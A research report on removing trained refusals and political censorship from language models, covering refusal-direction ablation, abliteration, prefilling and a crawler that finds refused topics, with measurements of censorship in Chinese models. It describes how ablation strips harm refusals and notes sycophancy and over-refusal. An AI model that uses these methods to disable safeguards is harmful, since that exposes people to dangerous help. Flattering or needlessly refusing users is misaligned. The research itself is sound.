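# Removing political censorship and other trained behaviors from language models by editing activation directions

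## Trained behaviors and how a direction is removed

A large language model learns in two phases. During pretraining, it learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from an enormous body of text. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant with particular behaviors. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the difference with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had only pretraining, gave George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling deadline and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which also had post-training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

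Post-training combines several methods. Instruction fine-tuning teaches the question-and-answer format from worked examples. Preference fine-tuning pushes the model toward responses that people rate highly, often using a reward model, a second network trained to imitate the ratings. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains the model on tasks where a program can check the answer. *Tulu 3* (2024) notes that most successful models come with limited information about their training data, code or recipes. Outsiders therefore have to infer what a model learned to avoid by studying its outputs or internals.

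The behavior researchers have studied most is harm refusal, in which a model declines requests it classifies as dangerous, illegal or abusive. Models can also refuse harmless requests. Lambert recalls that some chat models in 2023 would not explain how to kill a process on Linux, apparently because of the word "kill".

A politically censored model has been trained to refuse, deflect or give a state-approved account when asked about politically sensitive subjects. The clearest cases come from China, where the 2017 Cybersecurity Law and 2020 rules on online content require companies to filter what their services publish, according to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). The same study calls an outright refusal hard censorship and an evasive reply soft censorship. Some of the filtering happens in a company's online service, but some is trained into the model. *R1dacted* (2025) examined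 a locally run copy of R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and assembled more than 10,000 prompts that it censored. Smaller models trained to imitate R1 inherited the censorship imperfectly.

The models' internal activity also provides evidence that post-training is the source. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trained a pretrained-only model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series until its internal activity on ordinary prompts matched that of the chat version. The two models then matched on every other group of prompts tested except those on China-sensitive politics, where they still differed sharply. A Llama 2 pair put through the same procedure showed no such gap. The researchers limit their conclusion to Qwen's post-training and decline to infer anyone's intent.

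Post-training also produces less obvious behaviors. Topic limits keep a model away from subjects that are not dangerous in themselves, such as individual legal or medical advice. Abstention is declining to answer because the model lacks the knowledge. AI self-identification is the model presenting itself as an AI assistant. Lambert lists the phrase "As an AI language model" among the common signs that early chat models were over-optimized for their reward signal. He also lists sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. His example is an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, after which the model congratulated a user who claimed to be both a god and a prophet. He argues that preference data can reinforce sycophancy when it gives too much weight to sounding supportive.

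### Activations, contrast sets and directions

These language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a vector, or list of numbers. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. Researchers call this running total the residual stream and its value at a given layer and token an activation.

A common hypothesis holds that models represent concepts as directions in this space, so that the amount of a concept in an activation is how far the activation extends along some line. To look for such a line, a researcher assembles a contrast set: one group of prompts that triggers a behavior and another that does not. The difference in means is then the average activation on the triggering group minus the average on the other:

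r = mean(h over triggering prompts) − mean(h over other prompts)

Here h stands for an activation. Dividing r by its length gives a unit vector v, the direction. In a toy model whose activations have only two numbers, two triggering prompts might give (5, 4) and (7, 2), and two ordinary ones (1, 4) and (3, 2). The averages are (6, 3) and (2, 3), so r = (4, 0) and v = (1, 0). The second coordinate dropped out because its average was the same in both groups. Any systematic difference between the groups stays in, even if it is unrelated to the behavior. For example, if all the triggering prompts are longer, v will partly be a direction for length. More elaborate estimators, such as those in *Refusal Steering* (2025), are designed to reduce this contamination.

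Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align. It is their dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries) divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors, and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. For example, an activation h = (3, 4) has length 5, the vector v = (1, 0) has length 1, and their dot product is 3, so their cosine similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. Researchers use the measure to compare the directions for two behaviors. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) also uses it to gauge how strongly a particular question expresses a direction.

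### Ablation and steering

Directional ablation removes an activation's component along v and leaves the rest unchanged:

h' = h − (h·v)v

With h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), the dot product h·v is 3. The edit subtracts 3 × (1, 0) = (3, 0), leaving h' = (0, 4), which has no component along v. Applying the formula again changes nothing. The formula assumes that v has length 1. With v = (2, 0), it would subtract (12, 0) and give (−9, 4), which has a large component in the opposite direction.

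Activation steering adds a multiple of the direction instead:

h' = h + αv

With α = 2, the example activation (3, 4) becomes (5, 4). A positive α strengthens the behavior and a negative α weakens it. In *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), which studies refusal, positive values induce refusal and negative values induce compliance. Steering moves every activation by the same amount, regardless of how strongly the behavior was present. At α = −3, it moves (3, 4) to (0, 4), as ablation does, but it also moves (0, 4) to (−3, 4), while ablation would leave (0, 4) unchanged. Steering therefore changes the activations even on prompts that never expressed the behavior, on which ablation has almost no effect.

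Some experiments called ablation fall between the two. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, a study of political censorship in Chinese models, Frank (2026) multiplies the subtracted component by a strength factor. A factor of 1 is plain ablation, but the factors in his main sweep start at 2, which would turn (3, 4) into (−3, 4). Because this reverses the component, the results are weaker evidence of what happens when a direction is absent.

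Anyone with access to the weights can also make ablation permanent by editing every matrix that writes to the residual stream so that it can no longer write along v. This edit is widely known as abliteration.

### The 2024 result on harm refusal

Work on all these behaviors starts from a finding about harm refusal in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between its mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at each layer and at several token positions just after the user's instruction. From these candidate vectors, they kept the one that best suppressed refusal when ablated and best induced it when added, while otherwise changing the model little. They chose it using separate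 validation prompts and filtered out any overlap with the final test prompts.

They then ablated the chosen direction throughout each model and gave it 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set. The unmodified models refused nearly all of them, and ablation largely eliminated refusal. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, the share of replies containing a stock refusal phrase fell from 0.95 to 0.01, and the share that a separate safety classifier judged harmless fell from 0.97 to 0.15. The classifier is useful because a model can drop the phrase "I'm sorry" and still provide nothing harmful. The list of stock phrases also included "As an AI", so the measure counted AI self-identification as refusal. This matters little when all the prompts are harmful, but it would make the measure a poor way to distinguish refusal from self-identification.

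Adding the direction had the opposite effect. When tested on 100 harmless instructions, the models began to refuse, and Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Together, the two interventions support the claim that refusal depends on the direction and that adding the direction is enough to cause refusal.

Ablation had small side effects. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of general knowledge, science questions and arithmetic word problems moved by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods, dropped in all five models, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that its questions cover misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to the topics models refuse to discuss, so the edit may affect something the two tasks share. Subtracting the direction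 stopped refusal as well as ablation did, but ablation disturbed the model far less. On a measure of how badly a model predicts text typical of its own output (lower is better), Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 0.195 unmodified, 0.213 after ablation and 0.441 after subtraction.

Ablation can work less well when a model has a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. On a second set of 159 harmful requests, the edited Llama 2 7B complied with 79.9% when it had no system prompt and only 22.6% when it had its default one. The edited Qwen 7B showed no such drop, complying with 74.8% without a system prompt and 79.2% with one. Ablation evidently does not remove all of the refusal behavior that post-training put into Llama 2. Arditi and colleagues found that the wording of the system prompt did not fully explain Llama 2's drop in compliance.

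The refusal direction also predates post-training. When Arditi and colleagues ran harmful and harmless instructions through four pretrained-only models, the activations lined up with the chat models' refusal direction on the harmful prompts but not on the harmless ones, much as they did after post-training. Post-training seems to have built on a distinction the model could already draw, so they caution that their "refusal direction" might equally represent "harm" or "danger". If the same is true of political subjects, ablating a direction would stop the model from recognizing that a topic is sensitive instead of deleting a rule about it.

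### What later work has added

Later research still finds that directions can control refusal, but the geometry is more complicated than a single direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes cones of directions, any of which can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025), as summarized in *Minionese* (2026), separated a direction for recognizing harm from a direction for refusing. They found that a model can still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats its safeguards) has stopped it from refusing.

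*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant work on behaviors other than harm refusal. It estimated directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that treat the model as human, exceed its abilities or have no determinate answer. Typical cosine similarities between the directions were 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. Yet steering along any of them had almost the same effect on refusal rates. On Gemma 2 9B, each direction raised refusal to at least 92% on harmful prompts and at least 93% on benign ones. The style of refusal varied with the direction. The one from humanizing requests made the model stress that it was not a person, while others brought out moral judgments or professional disclaimers.

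Ablation separated the behaviors more clearly. Removing the safety direction suppressed safety refusals but left refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 on requests unrelated to safety. Ablating a direction averaged over all 11 categories removed 69.5% to 87.1% of refusals of harmful prompts, depending on the model. Directions from single categories removed far fewer, and the main safety direction removed no more than 14.1% in any of the three models. That figure is hard to reconcile with Arditi and colleagues' result, or with Joad and colleagues' own account of safety refusals collapsing. Estimating each direction from only 32 prompts per side may partly explain the discrepancy.

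Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, studied how many directions are needed to control refusal. One was enough for harm refusal, but even five were not enough when a model refused because an instruction told it to turn down every request. Ablating these instructed refusals had little effect in Llama 3.1 8B, and in Qwen2.5 3B it changed the refusals but damaged the coherence of the replies. They tested only these two small models, but the result shows that two behaviors can produce nearly the same words even though only one of them can be controlled with a single direction.

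### What would count as narrow

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports that Chinese models refuse sensitive questions much as they refuse harmful instructions, and for that reason it tests models with the refusal direction already edited out of the weights. Each trained behavior, including political censorship, may have its own direction, share one with harm refusal, or have none that can be cleanly removed. If political censorship uses the harm refusal direction, a user who removes it also gets a model that will help with dangerous requests. If censorship has its own direction, a user can remove it and keep the harm refusals. If it has no direction that can be cleanly removed, ablation will either leave the censorship in place or remove something else with it.

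Cosine similarity alone cannot show whether two behaviors are controlled separately, because directions that differ in angle may still affect the same behavior. Joad and colleagues found directions that differed in angle but had nearly the same effect when added, and Wang and colleagues found several distinct directions that controlled refusal of harmful requests about equally well. Ablating one behavior's direction and measuring the change in the other behavior gives better evidence.

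In this report, a behavior is narrow if ablating some direction stops it, even on prompts unlike those in the contrast set, and leaves other behaviors intact. Wang and colleagues set similar requirements, reliable control and little entanglement with other behaviors or abilities, but they also expect adding the direction to produce the behavior. Meeting that extra requirement is a weak sign of narrowness, since Joad and colleagues found that 11 different directions all met it.

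A censored model that no longer refuses may still repeat the government's account, so counting refusals can make it look as if the censorship is gone. A person or a reliable judge has to check the replies against the facts.

A model should keep its knowledge as well as its conversational style after a direction is removed. Frank ablated a political direction in four models and got accurate answers from three of them. The fourth confabulated in 72% of its replies, stating invented facts, such as the wrong historical event, as if they were true. Frank also ablated sentiment, formality and random directions as controls, because any edit might loosen refusals by disturbing the model. An effect specific to the political direction should not appear when an irrelevant direction is removed.

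A direction has to be tested on unfamiliar prompts because activations have so many dimensions. In Qwen3-8B each activation has 4,096 numbers, and Frank's contrast set had only 48 prompts. A simple classifier could therefore separate his political prompts from the neutral ones perfectly, and it did equally well after he shuffled the labels at random. Only testing on topics left out of the training set could distinguish a real political direction from an accident of the sample. Arditi and colleagues' direction did transfer to the harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a dataset they had not used to find it. But the refusals left over in Joad and colleagues' work suggest that it accounts for far from everything a model declines to do.

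## How political censorship appears in Chinese-developed models

Chinese-developed models censor political topics in at least three ways, and researchers need to know how the unedited model behaves to judge whether removing a direction removes the censorship. The most visible form is refusal, usually a short apology. A model may also give a state-aligned answer, which responds to the question but repeats the government's account. Reasoning models, which normally write out their reasoning before replying, also show thought suppression, in which they leave the reasoning section empty and go straight to the reply, which can be a refusal or a state-aligned answer.

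Since August 2023, China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services have required the companies behind these models to uphold "core socialist values" in their services and have banned content that incites separatism or harms the nation's image. A service that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before release. The regulator counted 238 services that completed this filing in 2024.

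### Refusal, length and accuracy on 145 questions

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models were BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Baidu's Ernie Bot, all from 2023, and DeepSeek, from 2025. The American models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two versions of Llama 2 and the more recent GPT-4o. The questions came from three records of topics the government suppresses or prefers not to discuss: events that censors removed from social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government blocked individually before it blocked the whole site in 2015. They asked nearly every model the full set in 100 separate conversations. They counted a reply as a refusal if it was under 100 characters long and contained a stock phrase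 such as "sorry" or "I cannot", a rule that agreed with human and model judgments more than 90% of the time.

When Pan and Xu asked the questions in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of them, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8%. BaiChuan's replies averaged 172 characters, and the Chinese models' replies were shorter on average than the American models' even with refusals excluded. The two groups wrote replies of similar length on the less sensitive questions, which suggests that a generally terse style does not explain the difference.

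Accuracy varied among the Chinese models. Pan and Xu called a reply completely inaccurate if it missed the key components of the correct answer. A correct reply about Gao Yu, for example, had to say that she is a journalist who was arrested. About 22% of DeepSeek's replies were completely inaccurate, compared with 8.3% for BaiChuan and ChatGLM and 6% to 10% for the American models. BaiChuan's rate may be misleadingly low, because it refused most of the questions and refusals evidently did not count as errors.

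In one inaccurate reply, a Chinese model answered that no official information identified Wei Jingsheng, a democracy activist, as a democracy activist. In another, a model asked about internet censorship left out the Great Firewall and stated that the government manages the internet according to law. In a third, another model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons.

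That last reply may not be censorship. Pan and Xu point out that a model with little training data on a subject will also make things up, and that decades of censorship have removed many events from the Chinese text that companies train on. Ablating a direction would not fix errors caused by missing training data, because it can only release knowledge the model already has.

Pan and Xu tested two other explanations for the gap in refusals. If the gap came only from censored Chinese training text, it should mostly disappear in English. All the models refused more in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. If Chinese models were weaker or more cautious in general, they should also refuse more on harmless subjects. But the gap was much smaller on the 30 of 145 questions about topics that people can look up on Baidu,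 China's censored search engine.

Neither control shows that regulation caused the refusals, as Pan and Xu acknowledge. Their comparison is observational, and companies in the two countries differ in many ways besides the law. The version of ChatGLM they tested came out before the Interim Measures took effect and refused far less than the Chinese models released afterwards, which suggests that regulation may have played a role. However, ChatGLM's academic origins could explain this just as well.

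The refusals can extend well beyond politics. DeepSeek declined to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. Pan and Xu also found, in manual tests, that some services delete a whole conversation or suspend an account after sensitive questions. Editing a model's activations could not prevent these deletions or suspensions, because the company's software carries them out.

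### The same request about China and about somewhere else

A model that refuses many political questions may be cautious about everything, not politics in particular. Liu, Yu and colleagues tried to distinguish these two explanations in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (September 2026). They tested four American models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash), four Chinese ones (ByteDance's Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) and two small open-weight models.

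The first comparison was between 58 harmful political requests, on subjects such as election manipulation and military coups, and 58 nonpolitical harmful requests of similar severity. The Chinese models refused 88.8% of the political requests and the American models 64.7%, a gap of 24.1 points. The gap on the nonpolitical requests was 5.7 points, 18.4 points smaller. This difference is weak evidence, because about a quarter of the ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four give one at least as large. It also depends on two permissive American models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and falls to −0.9 points without them. In any case, refusing to help plan a coup is closer to harm refusal than to censorship.

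The stronger evidence comes from 216 requests that a citizen might plausibly make. Liu and colleagues wrote them to ask for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, such as writing an opinion piece or organizing a petition about a pension reform. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, that were identical except for the names of the cities and the government. In English, the Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in an invented place. Kimi, for example, drew up a plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but when the cities were Chinese it declined and pointed the user to official channels.

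General caution cannot explain this gap, because each model received the same requests about China and about foreign democracies. All four Chinese models showed the gap. Doubao's was the smallest because it refused so much overall, declining 98.6% of requests about China and 61.1% of those about foreign democracies. The American models had a smaller gap, refusing 22.9% of the requests about China and none of those about foreign democracies, so some of the sensitivity is not unique to Chinese developers. An American model might refuse, for instance, because organizing a protest in China could put the user in danger.

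The Chinese models also refused requests to organize other people more often than requests to express an opinion (59.7% versus 32.6%). Even when the activity supported the government, refusals rose from 23.6% to 53.7%. Liu and colleagues connect this to earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors often tolerate criticism but remove posts that could bring people together. The increase varied widely between companies. Asking for help with organizing raised refusals by 49 percentage points in Doubao but did not raise them in DeepSeek, which refused nearly all requests of both kinds about China.

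Liu and colleagues then asked the four Chinese models to classify the requests instead of carrying them out. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly labeled criticism that involved no organizing 95.2% of the time. Yet when asked to help, they refused about a fifth of the requests they had labeled as not mobilizing anyone. This figure is provisional because it combines labels given in Chinese with refusals given in English. Doubao refused to classify most of the requests about organizing in China. At least in the other three models, an inability to tell criticism from organizing does not explain the broad refusals. This fits the earlier finding that a model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it.

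Liu and colleagues' comparison of Chinese and American models is observational, as Pan and Xu's was, because they did not assign models to countries. Two AI reviewers coded the replies, and a program settled their disagreements. Human coders found a similar gap in a sample of 480 replies, with refusals in 77.3% of replies about China and 21.6% of those about foreign democracies. In a Chinese-language rerun, whose coding is still preliminary, about 23% of the political answers were evasive or heavily qualified but not outright refusals, compared with 2% in English. Counting only refusals would therefore miss more of the censorship in Chinese.

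The main limitation for model editing is that Liu and colleagues counted blocks by a company's content filter as refusals, so they cannot tell how much of the behavior comes from the model's weights and how much from the service around it. The two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, together refused 36.8% of the requests about China and 22.2% of the others. That gap is much smaller, and it combines results from a Chinese model and an American one.

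### Thought suppression

Liu and colleagues ran their models with reasoning switched off, so their results don't cover thought suppression. Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, measured it in three Qwen2.5 models of different sizes that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. They used 1,455 prompts on subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive, 513 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones. They recorded whether each reply contained a refusal phrase and whether its reasoning section was empty.

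| Model size | Sensitive: refused | Sensitive: skipped reasoning | Sensitive: both | Harmful: refused | Harmful: skipped reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 25% | 60% | 25% | 7% | 2% |
| 7B | 32% | 75% | 31% | 23% | 5% |
| 32B | 44% | 75% | 42% | 26% | 3% |

None of the models refused more than 2% of harmless prompts or skipped reasoning on more than 3% of them. The models therefore skip reasoning far more often on politics than on anything else, including dangerous requests.

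The 7B model almost always skipped its reasoning when it refused a politically sensitive prompt, but it usually reasoned before refusing a harmful one. When asked to describe a medieval torture scene in graphic detail, for example, it wrote several paragraphs weighing its guidelines and the user's possible motives before declining. The final apologies look much alike, so a researcher who read only the replies would have no reason to suspect this difference.

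The 1.5B model skipped reasoning without refusing on 35% of sensitive prompts, the 7B on 44% and the 32B on 33% (the skipped column minus the "both" column). Cyberey and Evans found that these replies often followed the Chinese government's position. When they asked the 32B model about the geopolitical consequences of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, it replied that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times and that China is committed to peaceful development, without naming any consequences. Subjects such as Falun Gong, the Cultural Revolution and the Tiananmen protests tended to produce refusals, while questions about Taiwan's sovereignty and Tibetan independence tended to produce official statements.

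This behavior also appears outside politics. When asked how to use brainwashing to change someone's beliefs, one of the harmful prompts, the 7B model skipped its reasoning and praised the "core socialist values".

The percentages probably overstate how often these models censor ordinary political questions. One of the two sets of sensitive prompts contains only questions that an earlier Qwen model had refused, and the models in the table descend from Qwen. For the other set, Cyberey and Evans used a source that had expanded handwritten examples of what Chinese models would likely censor with synthetic ones. The comparison with harmful prompts is more informative than the absolute rates, because it shows that these models don't skip reasoning every time they refuse.

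A reply that skips reasoning is not always a refusal. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested how well an empty reasoning section predicted a refusal in a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 built on Llama. They used 300 replies, balanced between refusals and other answers. Recall was 0.96, meaning that 96% of the refusals had an empty reasoning section. Precision was only 0.60, meaning that 60% of the replies with an empty reasoning section were refusals. If the set was split evenly, 144 of the 150 refusals skipped reasoning, and so did about 96 of the 150 other replies. Among those other replies, the researchers found short answers to harmless questions and longer ones that agreed with official Chinese positions.

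They also forced the model to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions that it normally answered. It refused three of them, including one about types of tea and where they come from. So skipping the reasoning is not enough to make the model refuse. The test doesn't show whether skipping contributes to refusals on sensitive subjects.

Rager and colleagues found some evidence of a causal effect with a finer measurement. A model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit. They subtracted the score for "Okay" from the score for "Sorry" at the point where the reply begins. The difference without reasoning was 3.43 times the difference with it, which they interpret as a stronger tendency to refuse when reasoning is absent. That interpretation requires "Sorry" to outscore "Okay" in both conditions. If "Sorry" scored lower in both, as one might expect for harmless questions, a ratio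 above 1 would mean that refusal had become less likely, so the ratio is harder to interpret than the three refusals in 100.

Cyberey and Evans also treated the two behaviors separately, estimating one direction for refusal and another for thought suppression.

### State-aligned answers in place of refusals

A state-aligned answer may suit a company better than a refusal. Pan and Xu cite a report by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, according to which the regulator's auditors check for high rates of "appropriate responses" to politically sensitive questions. A model that gives the approved account should do well on such a check, but one that always refuses might not.

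Frank measured both behaviors in nine open-weight models. He asked 16 questions in Chinese, one accusatory and one provocative on each of eight subjects, including Tiananmen, Tibet and Xinjiang. He counted the refusals and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rate the remaining answers from 1 (neutral and informative) to 5 (government talking points that deny established facts). As a control, he paired the questions with similar ones about Western history, such as the 1970 shootings of students at Kent State University, and all nine models scored about 1 on those.

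| Model | Developer | Refused (of 16) | Slant of other answers (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Alibaba | 0 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Alibaba | 0 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | Alibaba | 4 | 4.83 |
| MiniCPM4.1 | OpenBMB | 0 | 4.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alibaba | 1 | 4.33 |
| GLM-Z1 | Zhipu | 4 | 3.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | DeepSeek | 2 | 3.54 |
| Phi-4-mini | Microsoft | 4 | 1.83 |
| GLM-4 | Zhipu | 3 | 1.08 |

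How often a model refuses is almost no guide to the slant of its answers. Qwen3-8B and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini each refused four questions, but Qwen's other answers mostly repeated the government's line and Phi's mostly did not. A test that counted only refusals would rate the two Qwen3.5 models and MiniCPM4.1 as the least censored of the nine, even though the two Qwen3.5 models have the highest possible slant scores. An edit that made Qwen3-8B behave like Qwen3.5 would lower its refusal rate from 25% to zero, but its users would learn no more than before.

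Frank argues that Alibaba's models moved from refusing questions to giving slanted answers over successive releases. The results only partly support this. Of 16 prompts, Qwen2.5 (September 2024) refused one, Qwen3 (April 2025) refused four, and the two Qwen3.5 models (February 2026) refused none, so refusal rose before it fell. The drop from 25% to zero comes from only four replies. The slant score was already 4.33 in Qwen2.5, which leaves little room for an increase. Gemini also tagged two of Qwen3.5-9B's 16 answers as resembling refusals because they were short scripted statements.

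The slant scores are also uncertain because they come from a single AI judge, Gemini. In a separate set of 96 replies from models Frank had edited, Gemini labeled 43 as evasive in the government's favor, but a human reader agreed on only 14 of them. The reader judged most of the others to be partly factual or empty filler. Frank therefore treats the slant scores as rankings, and he has not checked the Qwen3.5 models' perfect scores against human ratings.

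A human rater read 128 replies to Chinese-language prompts from four of the models and found government framing in 94% of those from Qwen2.5-7B, 78% from DeepSeek-R1-7B, 9% from Phi-4-mini and none from GLM-4. A second rater largely agreed about which replies were propaganda. The four models rank in the same order by Gemini's scores.

### How much the choice of prompts matters

Frank also screened 46 models from 28 developers through an online service, and the results show how easily small prompt sets mislead. He compared how often each model censored questions about China with how often it censored parallel questions about the West. With eight prompts of each kind, many models appeared to censor the China questions more, and some appeared to censor the Western questions more. With 32 of each, most of these differences disappeared. The China rate minus the Western rate fell from 88 points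 to 9 for Moonshot's Kimi-K2 and from 75 to −3 for one version of DeepSeek V3, but it rose from −50 to 74 for Baidu's ERNIE. Frank based his conclusions about the Qwen family on a set of 16 prompts.

In Frank's larger screen, 38 models returned enough usable replies, and 29 of them treated the two kinds of question about equally, including all the leading Western models he tested. Four showed a gap of more than 20 points: ERNIE and Qwen3-8B at 74, Amazon's Nova at 38 and a model from the Chinese company Meituan at 21. Nova is the only one of the four not developed by a Chinese company, and Frank suggests that its training data may explain the gap. Qwen3-8B's 74-point gap is hard to reconcile with its four refusals out of 16 in his other test, unless the screen counted more than outright refusals or the service added its own filtering.

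Liu and colleagues' September 2026 results also complicate the claim that Qwen models have stopped refusing. Qwen3.8 Max, a more recent model than any in Frank's table, refused 70.8% of their requests about China and 12.5% of the same requests about foreign democracies. Frank put pointed questions about politics and history to small Qwen models he ran himself. Liu and colleagues asked for practical help through Alibaba's hosted service and counted its filter's blocks as refusals. Frank's finding of no refusals therefore covers only two small models and 16 questions, and a Qwen model that answers questions about Tiananmen with official statements may still refuse to help someone organize a petition in Shanghai.

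## Discovering which topics a model was trained to refuse

A contrast set contains only the topics someone thought to include. If a model avoids ten subjects and a researcher knows of six, the researcher will use only those six to estimate and test a direction, and the other four may stay censored without anyone noticing. Developers rarely publish what they trained a model to avoid, so researchers need to discover the refused topics before they look for a direction.

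One way to find candidate topics is to start from an existing list of censored subjects. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) audits DeepSeek on 646 topics from China Digital Times, an organization that archives content censored in China. Chinese authorities had suppressed at least one article on each topic. The audit also includes 20 topics unrelated to China, to distinguish political censorship from ordinary moderation. Such a list covers many topics, but it records what the state removes from the internet, and a model may avoid more or fewer topics than that.

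Breadth also matters because, if all the triggering prompts concern one subject, the difference in means may be a direction for that subject rather than for refusing it. Joad and colleagues checked their 11 refusal categories for this problem by having a language model label each prompt's subject. Politics and law came up in all 11 categories, and the most common subject, violence and weapons, accounted for only 12% of the prompts. A contrast set for political censorship cannot range that widely, but it can cover many political topics if the researcher knows which ones to include.

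### Getting a model to list what it avoids

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. In prefilling, a researcher writes the first words of the model's reply or reasoning section, and the model continues as if it had written them. A suitable opening can keep the model from refusing when it normally would.

Rager and Bau (2025), in *Auditing AI Bias*, looked for the topics R1 was trained to refuse within days of its release. When they asked about the Tiananmen protests without prefilling, the model replied that it was not sure how to approach the question. When they prefilled a few words of its reasoning, it described the students' demands, the military crackdown and a death toll in the thousands. A different prefill made R1 list subjects it should not mention. In English it named seven, including Falun Gong and independence for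 Tibet, Taiwan and Hong Kong. In Chinese it gave five broad categories, all about misconduct by the government or the Communist Party.

Rager and Bau cautioned that they did not yet understand how these lists related to the model's behavior. Their caution is reasonable, because a model trained on text about Chinese censorship could write a plausible list of banned subjects without refusing to discuss any of them.

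### The crawler, stage by stage

The Iterated Prefill Crawler, which Rager and colleagues developed later in 2025, addresses this worry by testing every item on the list. It works in a loop, like a search engine's crawler following links from page to page.

The crawler starts from the generic phrase "a sensitive topic". It asks the model about the phrase and prefills the start of the reply so that the model lists things it should avoid. It keeps only the first ten items, because longer lists tend to become repetitive.

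Next, to remove duplicates, it translates Chinese items into English, tidies the text and converts each item into an embedding, a vector that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then discards any item whose embedding is too similar to that of an item it already has. Rager and colleagues chose the cutoff using 154 pairs of items they had labeled by hand as duplicate or distinct.

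The crawler then tests whether the model actually refuses each remaining item. The model writes six requests for help with the item, then receives them as prompts without the prefilled opening. The item counts as refused if the model declines to write or fulfill at least three of the six. This test removes subjects that the model listed only because the prefilled opening pushed it to list something. In an earlier version, Rager and colleagues used a fixed question about what the model thought of each item. That worked for subjects like fraud but missed refusals that depend on the form of a request, such as a question that leaves out essential details.

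The crawler adds every refused item to a pool and draws its next starting phrase from the pool at random. Items tend to lead to related items, so the crawl spreads from the generic phrase to more specific subjects.

When the crawl ends, a language model groups the refused items into topics. The embedding cutoff cannot do this alone, because two unrelated but equally abstract phrases can score as more similar than a general phrase and a specific example of it. The crawled model then picks the more sensitive topic in each of many pairs. Rager and colleagues turn these choices into a ranking with Elo scores, the chess rating system in which beating a highly rated opponent counts for more. They repeated the ranking with different random pairs and measured the agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones. Agreement was 0.82 with Elo scores when every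 topic took part in equally many comparisons, and 0.69 with win counts. The ranking is therefore fairly repeatable, but this does not show that the model refuses the top topics more firmly.

### A test with known answers

To find out how much the crawler misses, Rager and colleagues ran it on Tulu-3-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose refusal training is public. The model is a small relative of Tülu 3 405B. Its safety training data cover 36 topics, most from CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should not simply comply with, and the rest from two datasets of harmful requests. For comparison, the researchers also asked the model directly, in many wordings, what it refuses to discuss.

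| Category | Examples | Topics | Found by crawler | Found by asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful language | Hate speech, sexual content | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Malicious uses | Fraud, defamation | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Misinformation | Spreading false information | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Privacy | Private data about individuals | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Safety concerns | Copyright violations | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Social impact | Stereotypes, discrimination | 1 | 1 | 1 |
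| Incomplete requests | Missing details, false premises | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Humanizing requests | Asking for the model's preferences | 11 | 7 | 7 |
| Indeterminate requests | Subjective questions | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Unsupported requests | Output the model cannot produce | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | | 36 | 30 | 28 |

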